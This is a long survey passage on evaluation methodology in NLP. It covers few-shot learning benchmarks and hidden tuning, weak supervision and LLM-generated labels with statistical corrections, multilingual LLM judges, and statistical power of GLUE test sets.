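GPT-3 scores higher than PET on three of the eight tasks, and all three few-shot systems perform at about chance on WiC. Nearly all of iPET's lead over PET comes from CommitmentBank, which has 250 test items. Half of the CommitmentBank score is an F1 that weights its three labels equally, including a rare one, so a few answers can change the score substantially.

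Schick and Schütze also drew two more sets of 32 examples and retrained PET on three of the tasks, this time without the final classifier. PET averaged 68.0 with the original set and 63.2 and 67.6 with the new ones, compared with 65.4 for GPT-3 on the same tasks. Changing the 32 examples moved PET's average by nearly 5 points, so a different set could easily have turned its 2.2-point lead on the full benchmark into a deficit. The results still support the weaker claim that a model of this size can roughly match GPT-3, which was surprising in 2020.

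The unlabelled text mattered less than the method's description suggests. Leaving out the final classifier and letting the fine-tuned models vote raised the average on those three tasks from 66.6 to 68.0. However, the whole gain came from CommitmentBank's F1 on 57 development items, and RTE fell by 3.4 points. The classifier is useful mainly because it replaces a dozen models with one.

### Labels that nobody counted

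Schick and Schütze took PET's settings from their earlier paper and did not tune them on a SuperGLUE development set. But they chose ALBERT because it was the best model of its kind on SuperGLUE when trained on all the labels, so the choice relied on thousands of labels that are not counted in the 32. In their comparison on three tasks, replacing ALBERT with RoBERTa lowered performance by 8 points.

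Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, objected to this sort of accounting across the field. They distinguish three settings that had all gone by the name of few-shot learning:

- In *multi-distribution* few-shot learning, researchers have labelled data from many other tasks, and use it to design or tune a method before applying it to the new one.
- In *tuned* few-shot learning, the method trains on a few examples of one task, but researchers choose its prompt and settings on a large development set for the same task.
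- In *true* few-shot learning, the few examples are all there is, and every choice has to come from them.

They put GPT-3 in the tuned group, because OpenAI had used development sets to choose prompts. Perez and colleagues argue that tuned methods should compete against ordinary training on all the labels they used, which comes to 309 for RTE once its 277 development items count. (Methods that replace human labels with rules often have a similar hidden cost in clean development labels, as the next section describes.)

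They were also sceptical of papers that claimed to have used no development set, because it was hard to see how anyone had designed such elaborate methods without checking what worked.

### Choosing a prompt with five examples

The objection would matter little if a handful of examples were enough to find a good prompt. Perez and colleagues tested two standard ways of finding one with so few examples.

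Cross-validation splits the labelled examples into *K* parts, called folds. It holds out one fold, trains on the rest, measures the loss *L* on the held-out fold, and repeats this for every fold:

CV = (1/*K*) Σₖ *L*(fold *k*, given all the other folds)

Minimum description length treats prediction as compression. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 1/2, recording that label takes one bit, and at 1/8 it takes three. A model that has understood the task needs fewer bits in total. To measure this, the method reveals the folds one at a time and predicts each from those before it:

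MDL = (1/*K*) Σₖ *L*(fold *k*, given folds 1 to *k* − 1)

With prompting, "training on" a fold means putting it in the prompt. Each of the five examples was its own fold, and the loss was the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right answer. Accuracy would have been too coarse, because five examples allow only six possible accuracies and many prompts would tie.

The main test used LAMA, a set of factual questions, such as where Dante was born, that covers 41 kinds of fact. Each kind had about 12 candidate prompts. Perez and colleagues ran nine models, ranging in size from 82 million parameters to GPT-3, and averaged the results over all 120 possible orders of the five examples.

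Cross-validation and minimum description length both chose prompts that were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best prompt. On average, the chosen prompts were better than a random one, but they closed only 20 to 40% of the accuracy gap between a random prompt and the best one. For most model sizes, cross-validation beat the average prompt about 56% of the time and minimum description length about 55%, only slightly more often than chance. About 27% of the time, choosing a prompt with these methods lowered accuracy by around 13%. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation beat the average prompt only half the time, and in the worst 5% of cases it did about 40% worse.

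Using more examples, up to 40, did not steadily improve results in models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, and extra computing stopped helping almost immediately. Results on RTE, CommitmentBank and WiC were similar, although there were only three or four prompts to choose from.

The 5-to-7-point shortfall is probably overstated. The "best" prompt is the one that scored highest on the same 120 or so questions used to measure its accuracy, and picking the highest of several scores inflates the result. For 12 equally good prompts at 50% accuracy, the inflation could be as much as 7 points, so part of the shortfall may be luck that no selection method could have captured. The comparison with random prompts doesn't have this problem, and it is the more damaging result.

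### ADAPET without its development set

Perez and colleagues then turned to ADAPET, a successor to PET and at the time the best few-shot system on SuperGLUE. Its designers had used development labels to decide when to stop training and how many words to hide during it. With four options for each, there were 16 combinations. Perez and colleagues made the same choice using only the 32 training examples, and repeated the experiment on four different sets of 32:

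| How the settings were chosen | SuperGLUE average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Worst combination | 69.4 | 1.5 |
| Random combination | 73.9 | 1.2 |
| Minimum description length | 73.4 | 2.8 |
| Cross-validation | 73.0 | 2.1 |
| Best combination on the development set | 77.2 | 0.9 |

Giving up the development set lowered performance by 2 to 10%, depending on the task. Both selection methods did slightly worse than picking at random, though the difference is well within the noise.

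ADAPET's published average was 77.3, ahead of iPET at 76.8 and PET at 74.1 on the same development sets. With settings chosen from 32 examples, it drops below both, so the apparent progress from PET to ADAPET may have come from the development labels. The comparison is a little unfair to ADAPET, because the PET and iPET scores are the published ones and were not recomputed with settings chosen in the same way. A preliminary analysis suggested that reliably finding better-than-average settings would take several thousand labelled examples, which would be better used for training.

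### Splitting 64 labels several times

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *FewNLU*, accepted that few-shot methods need some tuning and looked for a better way to do it with few labels. Their procedure, Multi-Splits, works as follows:

1. Divide the labelled examples at random into a training part and a development part, and do this several times over.
2. For each candidate setting, train on every training part and score on the matching development part.
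3. Choose the setting with the best average development score.
4. To evaluate a method, average the test scores of the models that used this setting. To get a system for actual use, retrain on all the labels.

The Multi-Splits experiments used 64 labelled examples, divided four times into 32 for training and 32 for development. Four-fold cross-validation on the same 64 would train on 48 and leave only 16 for development in each fold. Multi-Splits lets the development sets overlap, so adding more splits doesn't make them smaller.

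To compare the procedures, Zheng and colleagues ranked the candidate settings by development score and by test score, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and 0 means that the development ranking does not help predict the test ranking. Across seven SuperGLUE tasks, the average correlation was 0.44 for cross-validation, 0.37 for minimum description length and 0.72 for Multi-Splits. On BoolQ, cross-validation scored slightly below zero and Multi-Splits scored 0.71. On RTE, cross-validation was marginally better, at 0.86 against 0.83.

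Multi-Splits had the better correlation between development and test scores, but this improved accuracy very little. The settings it chose averaged 79.0 on the test sets, and those chosen by cross-validation averaged 78.7. A correlation over the whole range of settings partly reflects how well a method identifies the very bad ones, which cross-validation can apparently also do. The stronger case for Multi-Splits is that its development scores are a more reliable guide to test performance.

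Zheng and colleagues used the procedure to re-evaluate methods that earlier papers had each tested in their own way. All of these results use ALBERT:

| Method | RTE, earlier | RTE, re-evaluated | WiC, earlier | WiC, re-evaluated | COPA, earlier | COPA, re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PET | 69.8 | 72.8 | 52.4 | 53.9 | 95.0 | 81.8 |
| iPET | 74.0 | 72.4 | 52.2 | 54.8 | 95.0 | 84.0 |
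| ADAPET | 76.5 | 74.3 | 54.4 | 58.1 | 89.0 | 81.8 |
| P-tuning | 76.5 | 63.3 | 56.3 | 55.5 | 87.0 | 85.3 |
| FlipDA | 70.7 | 70.9 | 54.1 | 57.2 | 89.2 | 87.5 |

P-tuning, which learns part of the prompt as numbers instead of words, had tied with ADAPET on RTE but trails it by 11 points in the re-evaluation. On COPA, PET falls from joint first to joint last. The re-evaluated PET is a reduced version of the system that scored 95, without the unlabelled text and the committee of models, so its fall isn't purely a correction of an inflated score.

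With ALBERT, ADAPET leads on average, scoring 74.4 against 70.7 for PET, which partly restores the case for ADAPET after Perez and colleagues' result. Switching to DeBERTa, a stronger pretrained model, nearly eliminates the gap (both score 79.0) and improves every method's score by more than the difference between most methods. Much of the apparent difference between few-shot methods therefore came from how well they compensated for ALBERT's weaknesses.

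Zheng and colleagues also report that combining methods brings few-shot learning within 3 points of RoBERTa trained on all the labels. They got that figure by trying every combination and choosing the best one for each task, so it has the same weakness as the scores they set out to correct.

### Different draws of the training examples

FewGLUE has one set of 32 examples per task, which makes methods easy to compare but does not show how much results depend on that set. *CLUES* (Mukherjee, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with five alternative training sets for each task, at sizes of 10, 20 and 30 examples, and no development set. Its tasks include SST (film reviews) and MNLI (inference with three labels), each with 210 test items. The table shows mean accuracy over the five training sets, with the standard deviation in brackets. The first three models were fine-tuned with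 fill-in-the-blank prompts, much as in PET, while GPT-3 was given the examples in its prompt.

| Model | SST, 10 examples | SST, 30 examples | MNLI, 10 examples | MNLI, 30 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, larger version | 63.2 (11.3) | 82.7 (4.1) | 41.7 (1.0) | 45.3 (2.0) |
| RoBERTa, larger version | 88.8 (3.9) | 90.2 (1.8) | 57.7 (3.6) | 61.6 (3.5) |
| DeBERTa, larger version | 83.4 (5.3) | 88.4 (3.3) | 44.5 (8.2) | 62.9 (3.1) |
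| GPT-3 | 85.9 (3.7) | 91.0 (1.6) | 33.5 (0.7) | 33.2 (0.2) |

With 10 examples, RoBERTa beats DeBERTa on SST by 5.4 points on average. If their scores vary independently and roughly follow a bell curve, DeBERTa would come out ahead in about one in five comparisons that use a single draw of examples for each model. Some of the variation in scores comes from the fine-tuning seeds, which also differed between runs.

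A small spread across draws can also mean that the model hasn't learned the task. GPT-3's MNLI score hardly changes from one draw to the next because the model is guessing among three labels and is right about a third of the time. Microsoft Research's *You get what you measure*, which announced the benchmark, recommends reporting the mean and variance over several draws on one fixed test set.

### PET's authors reply

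Schick and Schütze answered Perez and colleagues in 2022 with *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*. They argue that PET can combine several prompts and do better than any one of them, so researchers don't need to find the best one.

They first tested this on news articles, Yelp reviews and questions from Yahoo, with 10 or 100 labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled ones. They wrote 23 patterns per task. PET with all 23 consistently beat even the best single pattern, and four patterns were enough to come close to that. Adding nonsense patterns, made of random words with random words for the labels, barely changed accuracy, even when they outnumbered the sensible ones. The learning rate mattered more than the other training settings, but the same two values worked best on all three datasets. Artificial examples written by GPT-2 could replace the unlabelled text, usually with a loss of less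 than a point.

For the real test they used RAFT, which its designers had built to make hidden tuning difficult. Alex, Lifland and colleagues (2021), in *RAFT*, collected 11 classification jobs that somebody actually wanted done, such as spotting reports of drug side effects, sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types, and screening papers for a review. Each comes with 50 labelled examples, about as many as users of one research tool had been willing to label. They are a random draw, so some labels may be missing altogether. There is no development set, the organisers keep the test labels, and they score submissions once a week to limit what anyone can learn by resubmitting. (The answers to nine of the tasks exist elsewhere in public, but finding them takes some effort.)

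PET had an average score of 69.6, compared with 62.7 for GPT-3 and 73.5 for crowd workers without special expertise. Scores are F1 averaged equally over the labels and multiplied by 100. Schick and Schütze describe PET as close to human performance on 7 of the 11 tasks.

One of those seven results, on the task of screening papers, is not evidence of PET's ability. In that task, 49 of the 50 training examples had the same label, and PET gave that label to every paper. It scored 49.3, the same as always choosing the most common label, and beat the crowd workers, who scored 46.8. Schick and Schütze warn against reading much into that task.

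The lead over GPT-3 is also uneven. PET was 29 points ahead on the bank questions and 22 ahead on grading the reading level of articles, but slightly behind on four other tasks. GPT-3 was at a serious disadvantage on the bank questions and articles because its input limit of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) can't hold examples of all 77 question categories or many full articles. PET also used a special procedure for the bank questions, which turned each one into a series of yes-or-no decisions about possible categories.

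PET's final classifier also trained on the unlabelled test texts. RAFT allows this, and it suits someone who has a fixed set of 5,000 documents to sort. The result is weaker evidence of how well a system would handle new documents every day.

By Perez and colleagues' definitions, this isn't quite true few-shot learning either. Schick and Schütze chose question-style patterns, four per task, and a learning rate based on results on three other datasets with plenty of labels, which is the multi-distribution setting. That seems fair, because anyone facing a new task can copy those choices without labelling more examples. When training failed on two RAFT tasks, they detected the failures without extra labels, from poor accuracy on the training examples or from a model that gave every text the same answer, and fixed them by training longer.

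The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Perez and colleagues showed that a few examples can't identify the best prompt, and Schick and Schütze cite that result and designed their method to account for it. Scores that did depend on a tuned prompt remain open to that criticism. A user with 50 labels also still can't tell whether PET has worked on their own task, since checking would need a test set. Schick and Schütze call this a major obstacle to using the method.

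### Prompt sensitivity in newer models

The output of GPT-3-era models could change with a single comma in the prompt or with the order of the solved examples. Perez and colleagues averaged their scores over example orders, so the scores understate the risk for someone who writes one prompt and uses it unchanged.

Later models still appear sensitive to prompt wording. In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) tested five leading models of the time on prompts reworded without changing their meaning. They found that scores shifted substantially, including for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They recommend treating the prompt as a random draw, like the test questions, and estimating how many rewordings a benchmark needs to give a stable average score.

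Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, attribute much of the variation in scores between prompts to the rules for scoring answers. Some benchmarks compare the probabilities that a model gives to fixed answer strings, as GPT-3's multiple-choice scoring did. Others search the reply for exact wording. Either method can mark a correct answer wrong because of its phrasing, which can change with the prompt. Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. When another language model judged whether each answer was right, scores varied much less between templates and the ranking of the models was more stable.

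A judge model can make mistakes, and a lenient one would also make scores more similar across prompts. But the explanation is plausible for models that write free-form answers, and it means some reported sensitivity is measurement error that better scoring can remove. It applies less well to PET, whose fine-tuning teaches the model which words to use. Hua and colleagues varied the template around the question, so their result doesn't show how much a score still depends on which solved examples the prompt contains.

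## Replacing human labels with rules and language models

Few-shot methods are designed to learn more from a handful of labels. The alternative is to produce thousands of cheap labels without asking a person about each example. Weak supervision generates them from keyword rules, word lists, databases or low-quality crowd work, then trains a model on them. For film reviews, one rule might label a review positive if it contains "beautiful", "handsome" or "talented", and another might label it negative if it contains "than this" or "than the movie".

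A rule gives no label when the words it looks for are absent, and two rules can disagree, so researchers often combine rules by majority vote. WRENCH, a benchmark for weak supervision, has five rules for film reviews. They cover 88% of the reviews, and their majority vote is right 74% of the time. WRENCH also has 68 rules for sorting questions into six types, and their majority vote is right 63% of the time.

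A pretrained model fine-tuned on labels generated by rules often does better than the rules. By 2021, researchers had developed elaborate methods to increase this advantage, and they reported that on some datasets the resulting models did as well as models trained entirely on human labels.

### The clean labels behind weak supervision

*Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) re-examined these methods on eight English datasets from WRENCH. Four are for classifying texts (news topics, film reviews, business reviews and question types), two are for identifying the relation between two things named in a sentence, and two are for finding names. The weakly labelled training sets have 1,749 to about 115,000 examples. Each dataset also has a development set of 178 to 12,000 examples with clean (human) labels.

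They compared five methods, all using the smaller version of RoBERTa:

- Plain fine-tuning treats the weak labels as if they were correct.
- L2R gives each weakly labelled example a weight, and adjusts the weights so that the model does well on the clean development set.
- MLC trains a second model to correct the weak labels, again guided by clean examples.
- BOND repeatedly retrains the model on its own predictions.
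- COSINE does the same, with an extra term in training to limit the damage from wrong labels. It had the best published results on WRENCH.

All five relied on the clean development set, if only to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the development set alone, and this beat the weakly supervised methods in all but one case.

When the clean development-set labels were replaced with labels from the rules, the methods barely improved on the rules themselves, and the settings chosen with those labels were no better than random ones. This makes sense because such labels favour whichever model best reproduces the rules' mistakes.

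The methods didn't need thousands of clean labels, though, as their gains mostly levelled off at about 30 per class. Zhu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with small samples. COSINE used the clean examples to choose its settings, while the competing models trained on them directly. With fewer than five examples per class, COSINE was ahead. With 10 per class, fine-tuning with LoRA beat it on three of the four text classification datasets. For film reviews, training on 20 human labels worked better than training on 20,000 weak ones. On the relation datasets, the competing models often needed 10 to 20 examples per class to overtake COSINE. On the two name-finding datasets, they needed 50 and 400 sentences, and 400 is 0.3% of the weakly labelled sentences in that dataset.

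Direct fine-tuning used the same fixed settings on all eight datasets and always trained for 6,000 steps, so it had no hidden advantage. This setup comes close to true few-shot learning as Perez and colleagues defined it.

### What the noisy labels still add

Models can also learn from both weak and clean labels. Zhu and colleagues trained models on the weak labels first and then on the clean ones, which generally improved results even with five clean examples per class. Plain fine-tuning gained the most from the second stage, and afterwards it did about as well as the more elaborate methods COSINE and L2R, or better, with much less computation. With 50 clean examples per class, including the weak labels improved results by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

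The most useful clean examples are those that contradict the rules. Performance was best when around 50% of the clean labels agreed with the weak labels, and dropped substantially when more than 70% did. On film reviews, the rules are right 74% of the time, so a random sample of clean labels already exceeds 70% agreement.

Pretraining explains how a model can do better than the labels it learns from. Early in training, RoBERTa's predictions matched the true labels better than the weak ones did, and it started copying the rules' errors only later. Versions pretrained on 1 million or 10 million words, instead of about 100 billion, picked up the errors sooner and struggled to beat the rules at any stage. Zhu and colleagues suggest that weak supervision may be more useful for languages with little text, because fine-tuning on a few clean examples works less well without a strong pretrained model.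 But their own experiment suggests that weak supervision would also work less well in those languages.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, reproduced these results but argued that the datasets were too easy. They looked for the crossover point, the number of clean labels at which training on clean labels alone catches up with methods that also use weak ones. The crossover point was below 200 on four of six existing datasets, but above 1,000 on two harder ones, one of bank customers' questions sorted into 77 types and the other of Amazon reviews sorted into 31 product categories. On a third, where the task is to find unfair clauses in websites' terms of service, using both kinds of label was still about 5% better even with all 200 clean labels.

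Much of this difference comes from the number of classes. For the bank questions, 1,000 labels is only 13 per class, roughly what Zhu and colleagues had found sufficient. But the cost of labelling depends on the total number of labels, so rules can save real work when there are many categories or some are rare. The saving is smaller than the crossover points suggest, because the people who wrote the rules for the bank questions and Amazon reviews first studied 250 labelled examples of each. Writing the rules also takes work, and the bank questions have 209 of them.

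### Labels from a language model

A language model can now label data from written instructions, without any rules. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers about this practice in social science. Of these, 85 recommended it for at least some tasks, but more than half of the 85 disregarded the need to validate the model.

There is a good case for using models this way. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites earlier work in which well-prompted models matched or beat crowd workers at labelling emotions and stance (whether a text is for or against something). In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), having a model label the text first and a person check the labels cut annotation time by 65%. The model was reliable for categories with telltale words, such as the outcome of an episode, and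 weaker at distinguishing a character's attempts from their goals.

Some of the apparent unreliability of models may also come from the texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) ran each model with 64 prompts and found that the model's labels generally varied more on texts that people also disagreed about.

When a task needs experts, a model has to do more than match crowd workers. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), models labelled features of rituals, and their average F1 against expert labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.41, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.39. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, recommends checking the model again on every new task.

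### How an accurate model can produce a false finding

Even a fairly accurate model can mislead if its errors are unevenly distributed. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out that choosing a labelling model also means choosing a pattern of errors, which may be related to what the researcher is studying.

Suppose a researcher compares 1,000 posts by men with 1,000 by women, and 30% of each group are complaints. A model labels every complaint correctly, but also mislabels 5% of the men's other posts and 15% of the women's as complaints. Its labels are 93% accurate, yet they give complaint rates of 33.5% for men and 40.5% for women. If the labels were correct, a difference this large would arise by chance in only about 1 in 1,000 studies. Adding more posts makes the false finding look more certain. A model with the same accuracy but evenly spread errors would show no difference.

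### Correcting model labels with a small human sample

A researcher can estimate the model's errors from a small random sample that people have also labelled, and then subtract those errors. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) generalizes this method, building on older techniques from survey sampling.

Suppose the goal is the average of some label *Y*, such as the share of posts that are complaints, where a complaint counts as 1 and anything else as 0. The model's label is *f*. There are *N* posts with only model labels and a much smaller number, *n*, with both kinds. The estimate is

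(average of *f* over the *N* posts) − (average of *f* − *Y* over the *n* posts)

The second term, called the rectifier, measures how far the model's labels are too high or too low on average. The 95% interval around the estimate is

± 1.96 √( Var(*f* − *Y*)/*n* + Var(*f*)/*N* )

For example, a model labels 40% of 10,000 posts as complaints. People label another 200 and find 64 complaints, or 32%. On these 200, the model wrongly marks 18 posts as complaints and misses 4 real ones, so the rectifier is (18 − 4)/200, or 7 percentage points. Subtracting this from 40% gives a corrected estimate of 33%.

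The variance of *f* − *Y* is 22/200 − 0.07² = 0.105, and the variance of *f* is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. That gives the three possible estimates these intervals:

| Labels used | Estimate | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | 40% | ± 1.0 |
| 200 human labels only | 32% | ± 6.5 |
| Both, corrected | 33% | ± 4.6 |

The model-only interval is the narrowest, but it doesn't account for the model's bias. The corrected interval is as narrow as one from about 400 human labels, so here the model's labels help as much as 200 extra human labels would. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small human sample, so labelling a million more posts with the model would hardly reduce it.

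If the model were wrong on 30% of posts, with errors equally common in both directions, the corrected interval would be ± 7.7 points, which is wider than the interval from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the model's contribution by a weight chosen from the data. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels.

The method requires no particular accuracy from the model, but the human-labelled posts must come from the same population as the rest, and the model must be independent of them. A researcher who tries ten prompts on the 200 posts and keeps the best has used them as a development set, so the model's errors will be smaller on those posts than on the rest.

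### Changing the model or the prompt

Baumann and colleagues measured how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets and had 18 models label them with five to seven prompts each, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was significantly more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with both model labels and human labels and compared the results.

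GPT-4o had the lowest error rate. Where the human labels showed no significant difference, its labels showed one 26% of the time. Where the human labels showed a significant difference, its labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Averaging the two cases gives an overall error rate of (26 + 32 + 4)/2 = 31%. The smallest models had an error rate of about 50%, close to the 53% that random labels would produce.

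Some of these errors are mild, since a p-value that moves from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as a wrong conclusion in the study. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold, but the error rate remained substantial far from it. High accuracy didn't prevent them either. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 of 0.93 and still gave the wrong conclusion half the time.

A researcher who wanted a particular result could nearly always get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. This is not very surprising, because each task had at least 90 combinations. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, at least one would occur 99% of the time. Keeping the best of many random seeds creates the same selection problem, except that here the researcher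 selects a scientific finding.

Broad prompt choices, such as level of detail or whether to include solved examples, explained very little of the variation in errors. The analysis didn't distinguish between paraphrases, so wording may still affect errors.

The results also qualify the claim that models outperform crowd workers. Baumann and colleagues reused data from two studies that make this claim. The tasks where the risk exceeded 65% for some models include ones from both studies, on the ideology of tweets and on how tweets frame an issue. However, Baumann and colleagues treated the human labels as correct and removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so their study can't show how often ordinary crowd labels would have led to the wrong conclusion. The models they tested are also well behind those of late 2026, which should make fewer errors. Size alone helped only modestly, lowering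 the risk from 37% for the Llama model with 8 billion weights to 32% for the one with 70 billion.

They also tested two corrections similar to prediction-powered inference. With 100 human labels, one of them cut the false positive rate from 30 to 38% with uncorrected model labels to the intended 5%. But the corrected analyses missed real differences far more often, by up to 60 percentage points. This is partly because the samples were small. With 50 human labels in each group, a real difference between 30% and 40% would reach significance less than a fifth of the time.

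Using 1,000 human labels and no model gave an overall risk of about 20%, lower on average than any method that used a model. This comparison is biased toward the human labels because the 1,000 came from the same labels that defined the correct answers, and new annotators would have disagreed with some of them.

### Judges and the languages they were checked in

Language models also grade the output of other systems, which is called "LLM-as-a-judge". This is appealing for languages with few annotators, but a judge's error rates can differ by language. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones in English, but 90% and 40% in another language. A system that answers half the questions correctly in both languages would score 52.5% in English and 65% in the other.

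*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these two error rates into the estimate. In the simplest form of such a correction,

true accuracy = (share accepted − share of wrong answers accepted) / (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

This correction turns 65% back into 50% with the right rates, but it gives 64.7% with the English rates, so checking the judge only in English would remove almost none of the error.

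*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 33 papers that used such judges in multilingual or low-resource work, and recorded the languages in which each had checked them against human judgments or existing correct labels:

| Check on the judge | Papers | Languages in which they used it |
|---|---|---|
| In every language used | 15 | Include Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Swahili, Romanian and Turkish |
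| In some of the languages | 3 | 22 to 37 languages each |
| In English only | 2 | Also French, German, Italian, Chinese, Arabic and Russian |
| In unspecified languages | 3 | Include Thai, Slovenian and Romansh |
| Only for consistency with itself | 2 | 25 languages in one, more than 60 in the other |
| None | 8 | Include Arabic, Basque, Nepali and Yorùbá |

Nineteen of the papers covered at least one low-resource language, but low-resource languages made up at least half of the total in only eight of them. Six of those eight focused on South Asia. No paper covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language. Two papers covered Yorùbá, and neither checked its judge in any language. One of them, by Nandan Thakur and colleagues, compared systems in 18 languages and treated the judge's preferences as correct by default. In another paper, Duwal and colleagues used GPT-4o as the only judge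 of Nepali text, citing earlier work on its multilingual ability.

Studies that did check model judgments against human ones found mixed results. Ishaan Watts and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human judges in ten Indian languages, using kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa averaged 0.49 when the judges chose between two answers and 0.31 when they scored answers one at a time. Agreement on scores was particularly low in Bengali and Odia. GPT-4 and the human judges agreed much more closely on the overall ranking of systems, so a model can be useful for ranking systems even if its individual scores are unreliable. Dinh and colleagues reported a more favourable result, a correlation of 0.95 between model and expert grades on university-style science questions in English and German.

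Training a judge model for the language can help. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) fine-tuned models with 8 billion parameters on examples in English, Spanish and Basque. On Basque, the average correlation with the reference scores rose from 0.57 to 0.77. Keeping the grading instructions in English worked better than translating them. However, the reference scores were the ones GPT-4o had written each answer to deserve, not human judgments. On a second test, which did have human scores, the small fine-tuned judges did worse than large models that had not been fine-tuned, and fine-tuning could make the large models worse.

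## How small a gain the GLUE test sets can detect

On a small test set, a better system can easily score no higher than a worse one. Statistical power is the chance that a significance test detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers conventionally aim for at least 80%. The minimum detectable effect of a test set is the smallest true difference that it can detect with 80% power.

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated the smallest gain the test sets could detect for the GLUE tasks scored by accuracy. On the three smallest test sets, it was well above the gains papers were claiming.

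### McNemar's test

When two systems answer the same items, the usual way to compare them is McNemar's test. It ignores every item that both systems get right or both get wrong, because such items don't show which system is better. Write *b* for the number of items that only the new system gets right, and *c* for the number that only the old one gets right. If the systems are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and the difference *b* − *c* typically comes out at around √(*b* + *c*) in one direction or the other. The test statistic is therefore

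*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

The difference is significant at the usual 5% level if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. (Some papers square the statistic, in which case it has to exceed 3.84.)

MRPC, the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, has 1,725 test items. Papers that claimed a new best result on it reported an average gain of 0.63 points, or about 11 items. If the old and new systems disagree on 104 items, *z* is 11/√104, or about 1.1. This is far from significant, because two equally good systems would end up at least this far apart about three times in ten. With 104 disagreements, the new system would need a net lead of 20 items, or 1.16 points, for the gain to be significant.

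A true lead of 20 items still isn't enough for 80% power. The measured lead would fall below 20 about half the time, so the test would miss the difference about half the time. To clear the bar four times in five, the true lead has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher:

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(*d* / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of items and *d* is the share of items that only one of the two systems gets right. When *d* is 6% and *n* is 1,725, the result is 1.65 points, more than two and a half times the average claimed gain.

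The minimum detectable effect therefore depends on which two systems are compared as well as on the test set. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, gives an example in which a gain of 3 points is better evidence than a gain of 3.5 on the same number of items, because the systems compared in the 3-point case disagreed less often.

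### Agreement between GLUE models

GLUE keeps its test labels private, so Card and colleagues couldn't count which items each model got right. They obtained the test predictions of ten strong models instead, including BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. On a task with two labels, this is enough to count disagreements, because whenever two models give different answers, exactly one of them is right. They then fitted a formula to the pairs of models:

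agreement = 0.41 + 0.58 × (lower accuracy of the two) − 0.47 × (gap in accuracy)

For MRPC, where the best model was 92% accurate, the formula predicts that two models 0.6 points apart will agree on 0.41 + 0.58 × 0.92 − 0.47 × 0.006, or about 0.94, of the items. They would therefore disagree on about 6%, or 104 items. The formula accounts for 97% of the variation in agreement between pairs of models. More accurate models agree more because they make fewer errors on which they could differ.

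With agreement estimated this way, Card and colleagues calculated the minimum detectable effect for a challenger to the best model of May 2020. All figures except the number of items are percentages or percentage points:

| Test set | Items | Best accuracy | Minimum detectable effect | Average claimed gain | Forecast of the next gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 94.5 | 5.26 | 1.72 | −1.17 |
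| MRPC | 1,725 | 92.0 | 1.62 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| SST | 1,821 | 97.2 | 1.02 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 91.7 | 1.23 | 3.89 | 1.11 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 97.5 | 0.55 | 1.31 | 0.69 |
| MNLI, familiar genres | 9,796 | 91.6 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| MNLI, new genres | 9,847 | 91.3 | 0.68 | 1.29 | 0.34 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 91.0 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

(WNLI asks what a pronoun refers to, in the form of an inference task. GLUE's own paper counts 146 test items for it.)

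On WNLI, the average claimed gain is two or three items. Even if a new system corrected three of the old system's errors and made no new ones, *z* would be 3/√3, or 1.73, so no pattern of disagreements could make a gain of that size significant.

RTE has less than twice as many items as MRPC and a similar minimum detectable effect, but its average claimed gain is six times as large. Some of the papers in that average reported large early gains, as BERT did. QQP has 130 times as many items as RTE and can detect a gain about an eleventh as large. SST is only slightly larger than MRPC, but it can detect a smaller gain because its best models are more accurate and so disagree less. The claimed gains on SST are also smaller, so they are no easier to detect.

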